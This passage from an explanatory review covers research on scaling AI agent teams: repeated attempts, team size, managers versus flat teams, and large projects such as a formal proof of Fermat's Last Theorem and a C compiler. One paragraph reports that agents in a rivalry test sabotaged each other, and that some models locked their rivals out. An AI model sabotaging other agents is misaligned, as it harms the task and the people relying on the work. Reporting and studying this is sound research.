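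Better selection can narrow the gap when nothing scores the attempts. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) gave an extra agent tools to look through the full records of several attempts and combine what it found. This beat the other ways of using the attempts on six benchmarks with three models. The agent can take a fact from one record and a correction from another, while voting uses only the final answers.

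### Returns per token in long sessions

Li and colleagues also tested longer runs. When an agent tried to stop, they told it to continue until it had used a set number of tokens. Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, and in some cases it fell from the start. One Qwen3 model improved measurably on search tasks up to about 112,000 tokens of accumulated text, but not from there to 128,000. The researchers ran each task only once per budget, so they may have missed a small further gain. Accuracy still levelled off when they asked the agent to summarise its progress or gave it feedback from GPT-5. The method may cause part of the decline, because an agent that already has the right answer can't improve on it by continuing but may switch to a wrong one.

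In September 2026, Kaiyuan Liu, Qiuyang Mang and colleagues examined returns per token in *When Agents Slow Down*. According to Zheng and colleagues' summary, continuing a long session eventually yields smaller gains than starting independent attempts.

A blog post by members of the same group, Mang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Humans Still Beat Agents in the Long Horizon*, explains how to make that comparison. Suppose two players draw attempts from the same distribution and each keeps the best. If one has $k_a$ attempts and the other $k_b$, every attempt is equally likely to be the best of all, so the first player wins with probability

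$$\frac{k_a}{k_a+k_b}.$$

A player with twice as many attempts as its opponent therefore wins two-thirds of the time, which is a lead of about 120 Elo points. Each further doubling adds another 120. An agent that learns from its earlier attempts should improve faster than this. If it improves more slowly, starting afresh would give better results.

Mang and colleagues applied the test to a 2022 programming contest in which people had two weeks to improve their solutions. Agents running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 improved quickly for a few hours, but by the end of a day they were gaining less than repeated sampling would. The best human contestants kept improving for days and eventually overtook the agents. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one contest with five runs per agent, and newer models have surpassed the ones tested. The researchers also picked the human contestants by their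 final rank, which favours people who improved late.

Other tasks show the same slowdown. *SWE-Shift* (2026) varied the token budgets of coding agents whose projects changed while they worked. Each doubling up to 4 million tokens added between 0.79 and 2.67 percentage points, but going from 4 million to 16 million added less than 0.3. The agents solved at most 12 per cent of tasks, so they had not run out of problems to solve. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that doubling a session from six hours to twelve raised an agent's average score on one task by only 0.7, from 52.0 to 52.7. Adding a second agent for six hours raised the score more.

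Agents seem to narrow their search as a session goes on. In *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol wrote 36.5 per cent fewer tokens per response late in six-hour runs than in the first two hours. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes an agent that, after eight hours of rebuilding a program, devoted 52 of its next 55 checks to colouring code on the screen, although only one of the 173 tests it still failed involved colouring. It made no progress during those checks, while two new sessions started from the same code checked many features and passed more tests within half an hour. But on two other tasks, the old session kept improving.

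*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) tested a remedy. Four agents working in parallel either continued their sessions or discarded them and started new ones from the best solution so far. Over the next 30 proposals, continuing improved the solution by 1.9 per cent at a cost of \$27.51, while starting new sessions improved it by 7.0 per cent for \$13.97. Agents in new sessions typically edited 40 lines at a time, compared with 6 for agents that continued, and used about three times as much reasoning per proposal. The experiment had only three repeats, but the difference is large.

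Zheng and colleagues found that giving a working run's remaining time to a fresh one lost more than five points on both sets of tasks. This appears to conflict with *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, but the new sessions in that paper inherited the best solution, whereas Zheng and colleagues' fresh runs started from nothing. An agent's finished work seems worth keeping for longer than its memory of how it produced that work.

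Some of the apparent slowdown also comes from agents that stop early. On one of Zheng and colleagues' two sets of tasks, 66 per cent of runs ended because the agent decided to stop, and these stops accounted for 28 per cent of the flattening in average progress. Agents usually stopped just after submitting work, whether or not it had improved their score. Similar runs that kept going gained another 4.8 points on that set of tasks and 7.2 on the other.

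## Controlled experiments with teams of AI agents

Agents in a team can share what they learn, unlike agents making independent attempts, but some of their effort goes into coordination. Several recent experiments vary a team's organisation or size and are designed to keep the model, task and budget the same.

### Analysing companies and crafting walls

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made the broadest comparison. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Each model worked in five arrangements:

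- one agent alone
- separate agents, whose outputs a program joined together without comparing them
- a managed team, in which one agent assigned the work and checked what came back
- a flat team, whose members debated as equals
- a hybrid, with a manager and some direct messages between members

The table shows the success rate of a single agent, and how much higher or lower the rate was for separate agents and managed teams.

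| Task | One agent | Separate agents | Managed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

The changes are relative, so the managed teams' 81 per cent gain on financial analysis brought their success rate to 63.1 per cent. A question about a merger is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations, while the manager combines the findings. A single agent went through the sources one at a time and covered too few of them.

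Crafting can't be usefully split among agents. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid, and crafts the wall. A managed team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second, and the crafting to a third. The team needed only the third agent, because looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent can already see the inventory. The job has three steps of work and a serial depth of three, so $W/D$ is 1 and no team can speed it up. On a fixed token budget, a team can only do worse, because every message uses tokens that could have gone to the task.

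The token budgets were probably less equal than Kim and colleagues suggest. They say that every arrangement had the same total of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but they also report that managed teams had less than a third as many successes per token as single agents. Since the average success rates were almost the same (46.3 and 46.6 per cent), this implies that managed teams used about three times as many tokens. Some of their gain on financial analysis may therefore come from using more tokens, and their losses on crafting look even worse given the extra tokens.

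### The 45 per cent threshold

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts success from the model's ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the success rate of a single agent and several measures of coordination. In simplified form, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,P,$$

where $P$ is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero when $P$ is 0.17, which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45 per cent. Above that, they conclude, extra agents make results worse, because there is less left to gain while the coordination cost stays the same.

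The 45 per cent threshold could be much too high or too low, because the confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The 0.236 was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for all 260 results coming from only six sets of tasks. Results on both sides of the threshold also contradicted it. Flat teams raised the success rate on office tasks from 62.9 to 66.4 per cent, and managed teams lowered it on command-line tasks from 34.4 to 27.8 per cent. Still, the threshold correctly predicted the outcome for 94 per cent of the combinations of model and task in software repair and command-line work, so it is reasonable to expect teams to help less where one agent already does well.

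The full formula explains a modest share of the variation in the results held back for testing ($R^2$ = 0.373). A version with only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents reaches 0.360, so the coordination measures add almost nothing to its predictions. The formula is better at ranking arrangements, and picked the best one in 87 per cent of held-out cases. But those cases came from the same six sets of tasks as the data used to fit it, and it has trouble predicting success rates on a new kind of task.

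The paper's figures for "error amplification", 17.2 for separate agents and 4.4 for managed teams, are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on records of the runs. They don't mean that separate agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The paper also compares failure rates, with ratios from about 1.1 to 1.3. For example, separate agents failed 63.0 per cent of the time and single agents 53.4 per cent, a ratio of 1.18.

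### A hundred agents, ten teams or one team

Wang and colleagues asked how best to use a hundred agents when a verifier can score every attempt. They gave a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, 12 long tasks, such as speeding up programs for graphics chips, completing formal proofs and locating the source of groundwater pollution. Each agent worked for 12 hours, or six hours on one of the tasks. On most tasks, agents could submit attempts and see their scores while working.

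The researchers compared three ways of using the 100 agents. In the first, all the agents worked separately and the verifier kept the best result. In the second, they formed ten teams of ten and the verifier kept the best team's result. In the third, they formed one team of 100. Team members shared a forum but had no assigned roles.

Ten teams of ten beat a hundred separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27 per cent higher on average. The difference was greatest on a formal proof, where the best of the hundred separate agents filled 19.0 per cent of the gaps and the best of the ten teams filled 54.8 per cent. Separate agents did better on one of the chip programs, where almost every attempt failed, so teammates had little to share. They also did slightly better on a machine learning task that gave no scores until the end.

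The researchers tried a single team of 100 on only four tasks. Ten teams of ten beat it on all four, by 8 to 30 per cent. On two of the four, the big team did worse than the best of a hundred separate agents. All four scores fell when the team grew from 64 to 100. This evidence is weaker because each of those sizes had only one or two runs. In teams that large, the forum also stopped listing older posts once an agent had read them, so a better forum might have prevented some of the decline.

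### Why several small teams win

Wang and colleagues explain the result with a short calculation. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $N$ attempts lies near the level that only one attempt in $N$ exceeds. The chance of scoring more than $u$ standard deviations above the mean shrinks roughly like $e^{-u^2/2}$. Setting this equal to $1/N$ gives $u \approx \sqrt{2\ln N}$, so the best attempt scores about $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. A budget of $B$ agents pays for $B/k$ teams of $k$ agents, and their best score is therefore about

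$$V_k(B) \approx \mu_k + \sigma_k\sqrt{2\ln(B/k)}.$$

For one team of 100, the square root is zero, so only the mean is left. A hundred separate agents gain the most from luck, but their mean is low. If the standard deviations are equal, the best of a hundred attempts beats the best of ten by only about one standard deviation. Ten teams of ten therefore do better than a hundred separate agents if working together raises the mean by more than that.

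On a task called Graph Node Classification, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The square-root formula overestimates the best score in samples this small, so this check uses the exact values for normally distributed scores. The best of a hundred attempts is expected to be 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten 1.54. The best of a hundred agents should then score 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8, or 81.7, and the best of ten teams 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5, or 92.1. The measured scores were 81.5 for the best agent and 95.1 for the best team.

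Other tasks fit less well. The gain in this table is how much the best of ten teams outscored the best of a hundred agents.

| Task | One agent: mean (s.d.) | Team of ten: mean (s.d.) | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph Node Classification | 52.1 (11.8) | 79.0 (8.5) | +12.7% | +17.0% |
| Formal proof | 3.5 (4.5) | 23.2 (15.7) | +222.7% | +187.7% |
| Chip program, attention layer | 7.27 (3.27) | 13.12 (1.61) | +0.8% | +39.8% |
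| Gravity survey | 9.5 (8.6) | 22.3 (5.4) | −1.4% | +4.6% |
| Cantilever design | 7.81 (2.58) | 11.60 (0.12) | −17.5% | +1.7% |
| Ad placement | 62.0 (17.9) | 74.3 (1.8) | −28.0% | +0.7% |

The last three rows are the only tasks of the 12 where the model wrongly predicted that separate agents would win. In ad placement, a few failed runs inflated the agents' standard deviation, so the model predicts that the best of a hundred agents would score about 107 on a scale that stops at 100. The best actually scored 77.3. On the chip program, separate agents' scores clustered just below a level that teams exceeded. The means and standard deviations also come from the same runs as the measured gains, so even the good matches are not forecasts and show only that the normal curve describes those scores.

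On Graph Node Classification, working for twelve hours instead of six raised an agent's average score by only 0.7 points, to 52.7. The better of two six-hour agents, which use the same total time, averaged 57.6. Two agents that shared a forum for six hours averaged 57.4, so with two agents the benefit came from the second attempt, not from sharing. By the same formula, with a budget of 120 agent-hours, doubling the length of every session would help only if it raised the mean by about 3.4 points. These results come from a single task, and the six-hour scores are from agents that expected to work for twelve hours and might otherwise have paced themselves differently.

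### The best team size

With a hundred agents, teams of ten did best on three of the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried the full range of sizes. On Graph Node Classification, two teams of 50 both scored the maximum of 100, while the best of twenty teams of five scored 77.6, less than the best separate agent. With 20 to 50 agents in total, the best team size was between two and ten, depending on the task. Where the best size changed with the total number of agents, it grew as that number grew, as the formula predicts. Each extra team adds less when there are already many, so improving each team becomes more worthwhile.

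Kim and colleagues argue that once a team has more than three or four members, coordination leaves too little budget for thinking. They fitted the number of turns a team of $n$ agents takes to $2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724}$, which gives about 157 turns for a team of ten, compared with the 7 that a single agent needs. But when they tried teams of up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. The limit also depends on the total budget being fixed. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, each new member brought its own 12 hours, so adding members did not reduce the time each had to think.

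### How sharing shortens a chain of steps

One team of ten agents beat the best of ten separate agents on 8 of the 12 tasks. Both groups ran for the same time, so sharing must have added something. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple account of what sharing adds.

Suppose that a task needs $m$ improvements in a fixed order, that a verifier confirms each one, and that agent $i$ would take time $X_{ij}$ to find improvement $j$. Separate agents finish when the fastest of them has found all the improvements. A team moves on as soon as any member finds the next one:

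$$T_{\text{separate}} = \min_i \sum_j X_{ij}, \qquad T_{\text{team}} = \sum_j \min_i X_{ij}.$$

If one agent would take one hour on the first step of a task and nine on the second, and another would take eight hours and then two, each needs ten hours alone. Together they need three, because each can do the step it is faster at.

This matters because the improvements form a chain, and extra agents are not supposed to be able to shorten a chain. If one agent's search time for each improvement follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, $k$ agents find all $m$ improvements in $m/k$ hours on average, a speed-up of $k$. The limit of $W/D$ still holds, because a lucky search can take almost no time under an exponential distribution, so the chain has almost no minimum length. If each improvement also needed an hour-long test, no team could finish in less than $m$ hours. Parallel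 agents can therefore shorten the search time in a long project, but not the time spent waiting for results. The calculation also assumes that agents search in different directions. If five agents copy each other so much that they act like two, the speed-up is two.

Park and colleagues tested teams of agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 25 puzzle games from ARC-AGI-3, in which players have to work out the rules for themselves. The agents in each team shared their findings in a log. Teams of three solved 4.6 per cent of games, and it would take 13 agents working separately to match that rate. Teams of five solved 8.0 per cent, and it would take 33 separate agents to match them. All of the five-agent teams' successes came from four games. They solved one of these 65 per cent of the time, while 64 separate agents all failed at it.

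The team's advantage depended on how much each agent could do. In two games that compared equal total budgets, teams of five did better than one agent with five times the usual number of moves, but did worse than one agent with the usual number when the five had to split that allowance. Across all 25 games, separate agents were ahead until each had written about 400,000 tokens. This threshold may explain much of the disagreement between studies, since Kim and colleagues' trials averaged 4,800 tokens and Tran and Kiela's budgets were even smaller.

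In another test, agents wrote programs to pack irregular pieces into the smallest possible box. Sixty separate agents and twenty teams of three had three hours each, so both groups used the same number of agent-hours. The best separate agent filled 88.3 per cent of the space, and the best team filled 94.5 per cent. In that team, one agent suggested placing each piece where it would touch the most filled cells, but its program was too slow to be much use. A second agent read the idea in the log and wrote a faster version. The third improved the rule by also counting the walls of the box.

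Sharing did not help on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where the official tests run only after the agents finish. Teams of two solved 60.7 per cent of the tasks, while at least one of two separate agents succeeded on 62.4 per cent. The difference is too small to mean much with so few runs, but there was no sign of the large gains seen on tasks where agents could check their progress.

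A search for software bugs also showed how much the gain depends on the task. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. These totals aren't directly comparable because the separate agents were told to search only the core code of each project. Within that code, the two methods found about as many vulnerabilities per token. Agents can search different files for bugs independently, so sharing helps less. Only 12 vulnerabilities were found by both methods, so using both would find more than using either alone.

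### Compromise and copying

Agents that cannot check an answer have to decide whom to believe. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four agents rank 15 items by their usefulness after a shipwreck or a crash on the Moon. One agent in each team had the official experts' reasoning. After discussion, the teams' errors were 56 per cent larger than that agent's in the shipwreck task and 79 per cent larger in the Moon task. Telling the teams which agent was the expert did not help, although groups of people usually do as well as their expert once they know who it is.

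The agents tended to compromise. In one discussion, the expert explained that a heater should stay low on the list because spacesuits control their own temperature, and a teammate then proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse on the Moon task, and the gap between team and expert widened as teams grew from two to four to eight members. Compromising also protected teams when one member tried to sabotage the ranking. These experiments used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which are old, small models.

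The paper also reports that teams of stronger models fell 6.3 to 41.1 per cent short on standard benchmarks. Those figures compare the team with an ideal that picks a correct member on every question whenever there is one. Compared with the best single member, the teams did much better:

| Benchmark | Best member | Team | Team told who is most expert | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
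| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79.0% |

On four of the five benchmarks, the team scored within two points of its best member, a small difference given that each benchmark had only 100 questions. When the team was told which member was most expert on each question, it beat its best member on four of the five. Nobody would normally have that information, but the result shows that these teams could use expertise once it was identified. The title's claim fits the survival tasks better than the benchmarks. Still, a team that only matches its best member is poor value, because it costs several times as much.

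Discussion also makes ideas more alike. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents write research proposals and estimated how many distinct ideas each set of proposals contained. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the number of distinct ideas per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

How a group was organised made a larger difference. Groups of agents playing junior researchers scored 8.08 on the measure of distinct ideas, compared with 4.65 for groups playing experts from different fields. The experts' proposals scored slightly higher for quality, 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88, but the judge was the same model that had written most of the proposals. Agents playing senior researchers produced more varied ideas than juniors when they talked as equals, so seniority alone did not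 reduce variety. Variety at the start increased when agents wrote down their ideas before seeing any others, and agents split into subgroups kept criticising each other for longer.

Ten separate teams are subgroups of this kind. Agents in Wang and colleagues' teams copied their teammates quickly. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a new best solution within ten minutes after it appeared. If the idea leads to a dead end, the whole team may follow it, but the other nine teams can't see it and keep looking elsewhere.

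### Flat teams and managers

Managers seem to help in Kim and colleagues' study but hurt in Wang and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager that assigned work to nine other agents, who could not talk to each other. On all three tasks compared, managed teams did worse than both flat teams and separate agents at every budget. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average flat team scored 76.5.

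The studies conflict mostly because they compared managers with different things. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, flat teams succeeded 47.7 per cent of the time on average, slightly more than managed teams at 46.3 per cent. Flat teams did better on web research, office tasks and crafting, while managed teams led by about two points on financial analysis and one on software repair. The manager's large advantage was over separate agents, whose outputs nobody compared. In Wang and colleagues' study, a verifier picked the best of the separate agents' results, so a manager that checked the work had much less to add.

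The tasks and budgets also differed. A manager who knows what a financial report should contain can divide it up in advance, but has little basis for assigning work on a chip program, because nobody knows beforehand which idea will speed it up. Managed teams in the first study took about 28 turns per task. Those in the second worked for 12 hours, and their workers repeatedly waited for instructions and heard of discoveries only through the manager. A manager therefore seems most useful when a task has obvious parts and no automatic score, though the two studies were very different and neither varied these conditions one at a time.

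Leaders rarely emerged in flat teams. In only 5 of 707 runs did one agent give most of the instructions throughout. In one of these, an agent took charge minutes after a teammate's breakthrough, set rules for the group and gave each member a step to try. The others followed its orders, and one spent about fifty minutes mostly waiting. The team finished fourth out of ten teams of the same size.

### Teams of small models against one larger model

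Wang and colleagues also compared their small model with GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger one, at equal cost. Running one small agent cost about \$18, or \$22 on the chip programs, so a team of ten cost roughly as much as one or two GPT-5.6-sol agents. For the price of five GPT-5.6-sol agents, teams of small agents did better on four of eight tasks. On the formal proof, eight teams reached 52.0 and the five GPT-5.6-sol agents 47.9. On Graph Node Classification, one GPT-5.6-sol agent scored 83.0, more than the small model could achieve for the same money, but at five times the price the teams scored 86.9 and the GPT-5.6-sol agents 84.6.

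The formula suggests why the larger model lost ground. Its scores were high on average but varied little, so more attempts barely raised its best score. The small model's teams varied more, and their best score kept improving with more attempts. When costs were calculated from list prices per token instead of the cost of renting chips, the small model won six of the eight comparisons. The GPT-5.6-sol agents all worked separately, so the result shows that several cheap teams can match a few expensive agents on half of these tasks, but not how well teams of the expensive model would have done.

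*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* reports that on tasks that need many tools, teams of small models, each with a manager and a few specialists, consistently beat substantially larger single models. The manager's ability mattered most, and letting the specialists reason at length helped little or made results worse. Kim and colleagues found the reverse on web research, where strong workers under a weak manager did better than weak workers under a strong one. With Anthropic's models, a weak manager with strong workers also beat a team of all strong models, by 42 per cent to 32. The agent that does the hardest part of the task may be the one that needs the better model. In web research the workers do most of the searching, while a task with many tools may depend more on the manager's plan.

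### Do better models coordinate better?

Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each swarm ran on one of five Claude models. The agents shared a forum and a code repository, and could propose changes to the code for others to merge into the main version. Some swarms were told only to form teams, some had a list of teams to form, and some had a chief executive that assigned work. How the swarms were organized made little difference, and all the games were bad, with baffling controls and a pace too fast for people.

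The models differed a lot in how they worked together. As swarms grew, a smaller share of the proposed changes made it into the game, and the share fell steeply for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents they proposed 876 and 980 changes, most of which conflicted with other changes or were never merged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five, merged most of its changes while its agents also worked on each other's code. The number of merged changes is easy to count but is a poor measure of quality, and better coordination did not produce a good game.

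Newer models also did better when each agent held a different part of the evidence. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as job candidates, when the facts all four knew pointed to the wrong one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so most of the weaker groups' failures came from not sharing or not believing the decisive facts. Even Mythos 5 did somewhat worse when the facts were divided among four agents.

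However, whether agents cooperate depends on what they are trying to do as well as on their skill. In another test, three agents had to rewrite the same program in three different languages without knowing about each other. All the models began to sabotage their rivals. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs, but the Mythos models often locked the others out first. A more capable agent can win such a fight faster.

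Better models may also benefit less from teams. Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison on eight tasks with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Teams did better on three tasks, separate agents did better on two, and they tied on the other three. On some tasks, the stronger model scored close to the maximum alone. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that teams add less where one agent does well. A model can therefore become better at teamwork even as working in a team improves its results less. To separate these two effects, an experiment would have to choose tasks for each model so that all the models had the same success rate when working alone. None of these studies did this.

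## Large AI agent teams on real projects

Controlled experiments use tasks small enough to repeat, but the largest teams of AI agents have worked on projects that their owners ran only once, usually without giving the same job to a single agent for comparison. Accounts of these projects show that a result is possible and often suggest how it came about, but we can't learn from them how common it is or how much the team's size contributed to it.

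### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalising such a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step, including those that mathematicians skip. Mathematicians expected a formal proof of the theorem to take years. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete one that dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days. The agents wrote about six billion tokens and proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500. People occasionally told them what to work on next but wrote none of the mathematics.

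Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the obvious arrangement, in which agents fill gaps in a shared set of files, works badly for large teams. The agents' changes interfere with each other, and a change to one file can force the computer to recheck every file that depends on it.

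Prove2Me stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof, in a graph that links every theorem to the ones its proof uses. Nobody can edit a statement once it is in the graph. An agent may use a statement that nobody has proved yet, and the platform marks the agent's theorem as proved once others have proved everything it relies on. If theorem A follows from B and C, one agent can derive A from them while a second proves B and a third proves C, and none of them has to read the others' work. The graph also replaces the memory that the agents lacked, since an agent that has forgotten yesterday's work can look up which statements are still unproved.

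Because the agents worked in isolation, they duplicated work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes Claude's assessment of the finished proof. Claude found that about two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat one in another file word for word, and about a fifth of the lines are copies. One basic lemma appears in over 300 files.

### Four years of writing

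Anthropic did not publish the speed of the internal model it used. Suppose that it wrote 50 tokens per second, close to the standard speed of Claude Opus 5. A single stream of text would then have taken

$$\frac{6\times 10^9}{50} = 1.2\times 10^8 \text{ seconds},$$

or 3.8 years. The team took 11 days, so working in parallel shortened the writing about 126-fold. Fast mode, at 2.5 times the speed, would have cut the single stream only to about a year and a half.

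The ratio of 126 is the average number of streams that must have run at once to write so much in 11 days, assuming 50 tokens per second. That is more than "dozens", so either the model was faster or some agents ran several streams. At 100 tokens per second, the ratio would be 63.

Neither figure is a measured speed-up. A single agent could have reused its own lemmas and written less, but it would have had to wait for Lean to check its work. It might never have finished, because the early attempts failed from memory problems long before reaching four years of work.

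### How deep was the graph?

A long chain of theorems, each resting on the one before, may limit how much a team can help. Anthropic's accounts of the run give the number of theorems but not the length of the longest chain. A dependency graph of similar size gives some idea of that length. In *FormaTheoria*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used agents to formalise parts of the classification of finite simple groups, including the Bender–Suzuki theorem, which rests on 30,298 definitions and theorems written for the project. Half of these have at most two links below them, but the longest chain has 458, and at one point 19 levels in a row have a single item each. If every item took equally long and had to wait for the ones below it, a team could be at most 66 times as fast as one agent.

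On Prove2Me, agents can prove a statement before the statements it depends on have been proved. The last open statement in the Fermat project was proved at about 10 pm on the eleventh day. Within a minute, the platform had marked two of the deepest parts of the argument, and then Fermat's Last Theorem itself, as proved, because agents had already written the arguments leading from that statement to the theorem. The length of the logical chain is therefore a poor guide to how much of the work has to be done in sequence.

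Finding the right statements does have to happen in sequence. If agents split each theorem into five simpler ones, seven rounds of splitting are enough to produce 30,000 statements, so even this sequence can be short. It gets longer when a statement turns out to be false, because everything that relied on it may need to change. Agents therefore usually checked each other's statements before anyone tried to prove them. On the ninth day they found a false one, corrected it, and finished the whole branch less than three hours later. They were poor at estimating how much work was left. One step they expected to take weeks took two hours and sixteen minutes.

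All this was possible because a proof already existed. Agents could take many of the intermediate statements from the published literature and prove them in parallel. Wiles had no such statements to work from when a reviewer found a gap in his first version, and he spent a year looking for a way round it. A thousand assistants could not have divided up that search by proving separate lemmas, because nobody knew what the lemmas were.

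### Ten provers against one

Nie and colleagues also had agents prove Glauberman's Z* theorem twice, once with one prover at a time and once with up to ten, a comparison that the Fermat project lacks. With up to ten provers, the proof took 12.3 hours instead of 51.4, a 4.2-fold speed-up, and used 46 per cent more tokens.

By Amdahl's law, a job that is about 15 per cent serial would behave like this, and its speed-up could never exceed 6.5. The longest single piece of work took 7.6 hours, which gives a similar limit of 6.8 unless that piece can be split. The result comes from one theorem and one run of each kind. The agents also had correct statements of all the theorems from the start, so the test left out the work of finding them.

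The agents may have used some of the extra tokens to learn the same background several times. In another test, Nie and colleagues had agents prove 21 related theorems one after another. A single agent that kept its memory throughout used 18 per cent fewer tokens than 21 fresh sessions and finished in 17.3 hours instead of 23.6.

### From dozens of agents to a thousand

In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) report that 1,000 agents later reproduced the Fermat proof with general tools and a shared database. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that what is probably the same run took 30 hours, about a ninth of the original 11 days.

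The two runs are too different to give a usable estimate of what the extra agents added. Comparing them would put the marginal return on extra agents at about 0.6 if the first team had 25 agents, and about 0.9 if it had 90. But the second run used a newer model, Fable 5.2, which writes up to 30 per cent faster than the previous version and reasons better, so some of the gain came from the model. The second team also had different tools, and by then somebody had already shown that the job could be done.

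Other projects show that the number of agents is by itself a poor guide to output. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used 30,000 agents to turn a 500-page mathematics textbook into 130,000 lines of Lean in one week. On Prove2Me, six agents wrote 151,000 lines for another textbook in 13 days. The six agents used newer models and worked on a different book, so Chen and colleagues rightly don't credit their platform with the whole difference.

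They do point to a bottleneck in the larger project, where every change had to pass through one queue before it joined the shared code. If each change took two minutes to merge, for example, the queue could handle at most 5,040 changes a week, however many agents were waiting. Separating statements from proofs removes much of that queue, so more agents can usefully work at once.

### A compiler and an undivided kernel

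In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a project from early 2026 in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under \$20,000. The team had no manager, and an agent claimed a task by creating a file named after it. If two agents claimed the same task, the second had to choose another.

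At first the work was easy to divide, because the compiler failed many separate tests and each agent could pick a different one. Once it passed 99 per cent of them, each agent worked on compiling a different small program. Then they moved on to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which was one large task instead of many separate ones. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

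Carlini used GCC, an established compiler known to work, to let the agents divide the work again. Each agent compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault lay in the files compiled with the new compiler, and the agent could narrow the search by compiling more of them with GCC. Finding one bad file among 1,024 by halving takes ten rounds. Different agents could now find different bugs at the same time, whereas previously each bug had hidden the next. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and these needed another method.

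Only the test had changed, not the bugs. A task may therefore look serial only because its verifier reports one fault at a time, and improving the verifier can help a team more than adding members.

The token arithmetic gives a very different result here than it did for Fermat. The agents wrote 140 million tokens, which one stream at 50 tokens per second could write in 32 days, only 2.3 times as long as the team took. If all 16 agents ran throughout, each averaged about seven tokens per second, so they must have spent most of their time on other things, such as reading and running tests. A single agent would have had to do much of that work too. The true speed-up was probably between 2 and 16, but nobody ran a single agent for comparison.

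The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, though it relied on GCC for one part of the process on one of them. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations turned off. By the end, new features and fixes often broke existing functions, and Carlini thought the project had nearly reached the limits of the model, Claude Opus 4.6. The previous version, Opus 4.5, could produce a compiler that passed large sets of tests but could not compile any large real program. Moving to a better model helped, but adding more copies of either model might not have helped much once it neared its limits.

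### The enormous theorem

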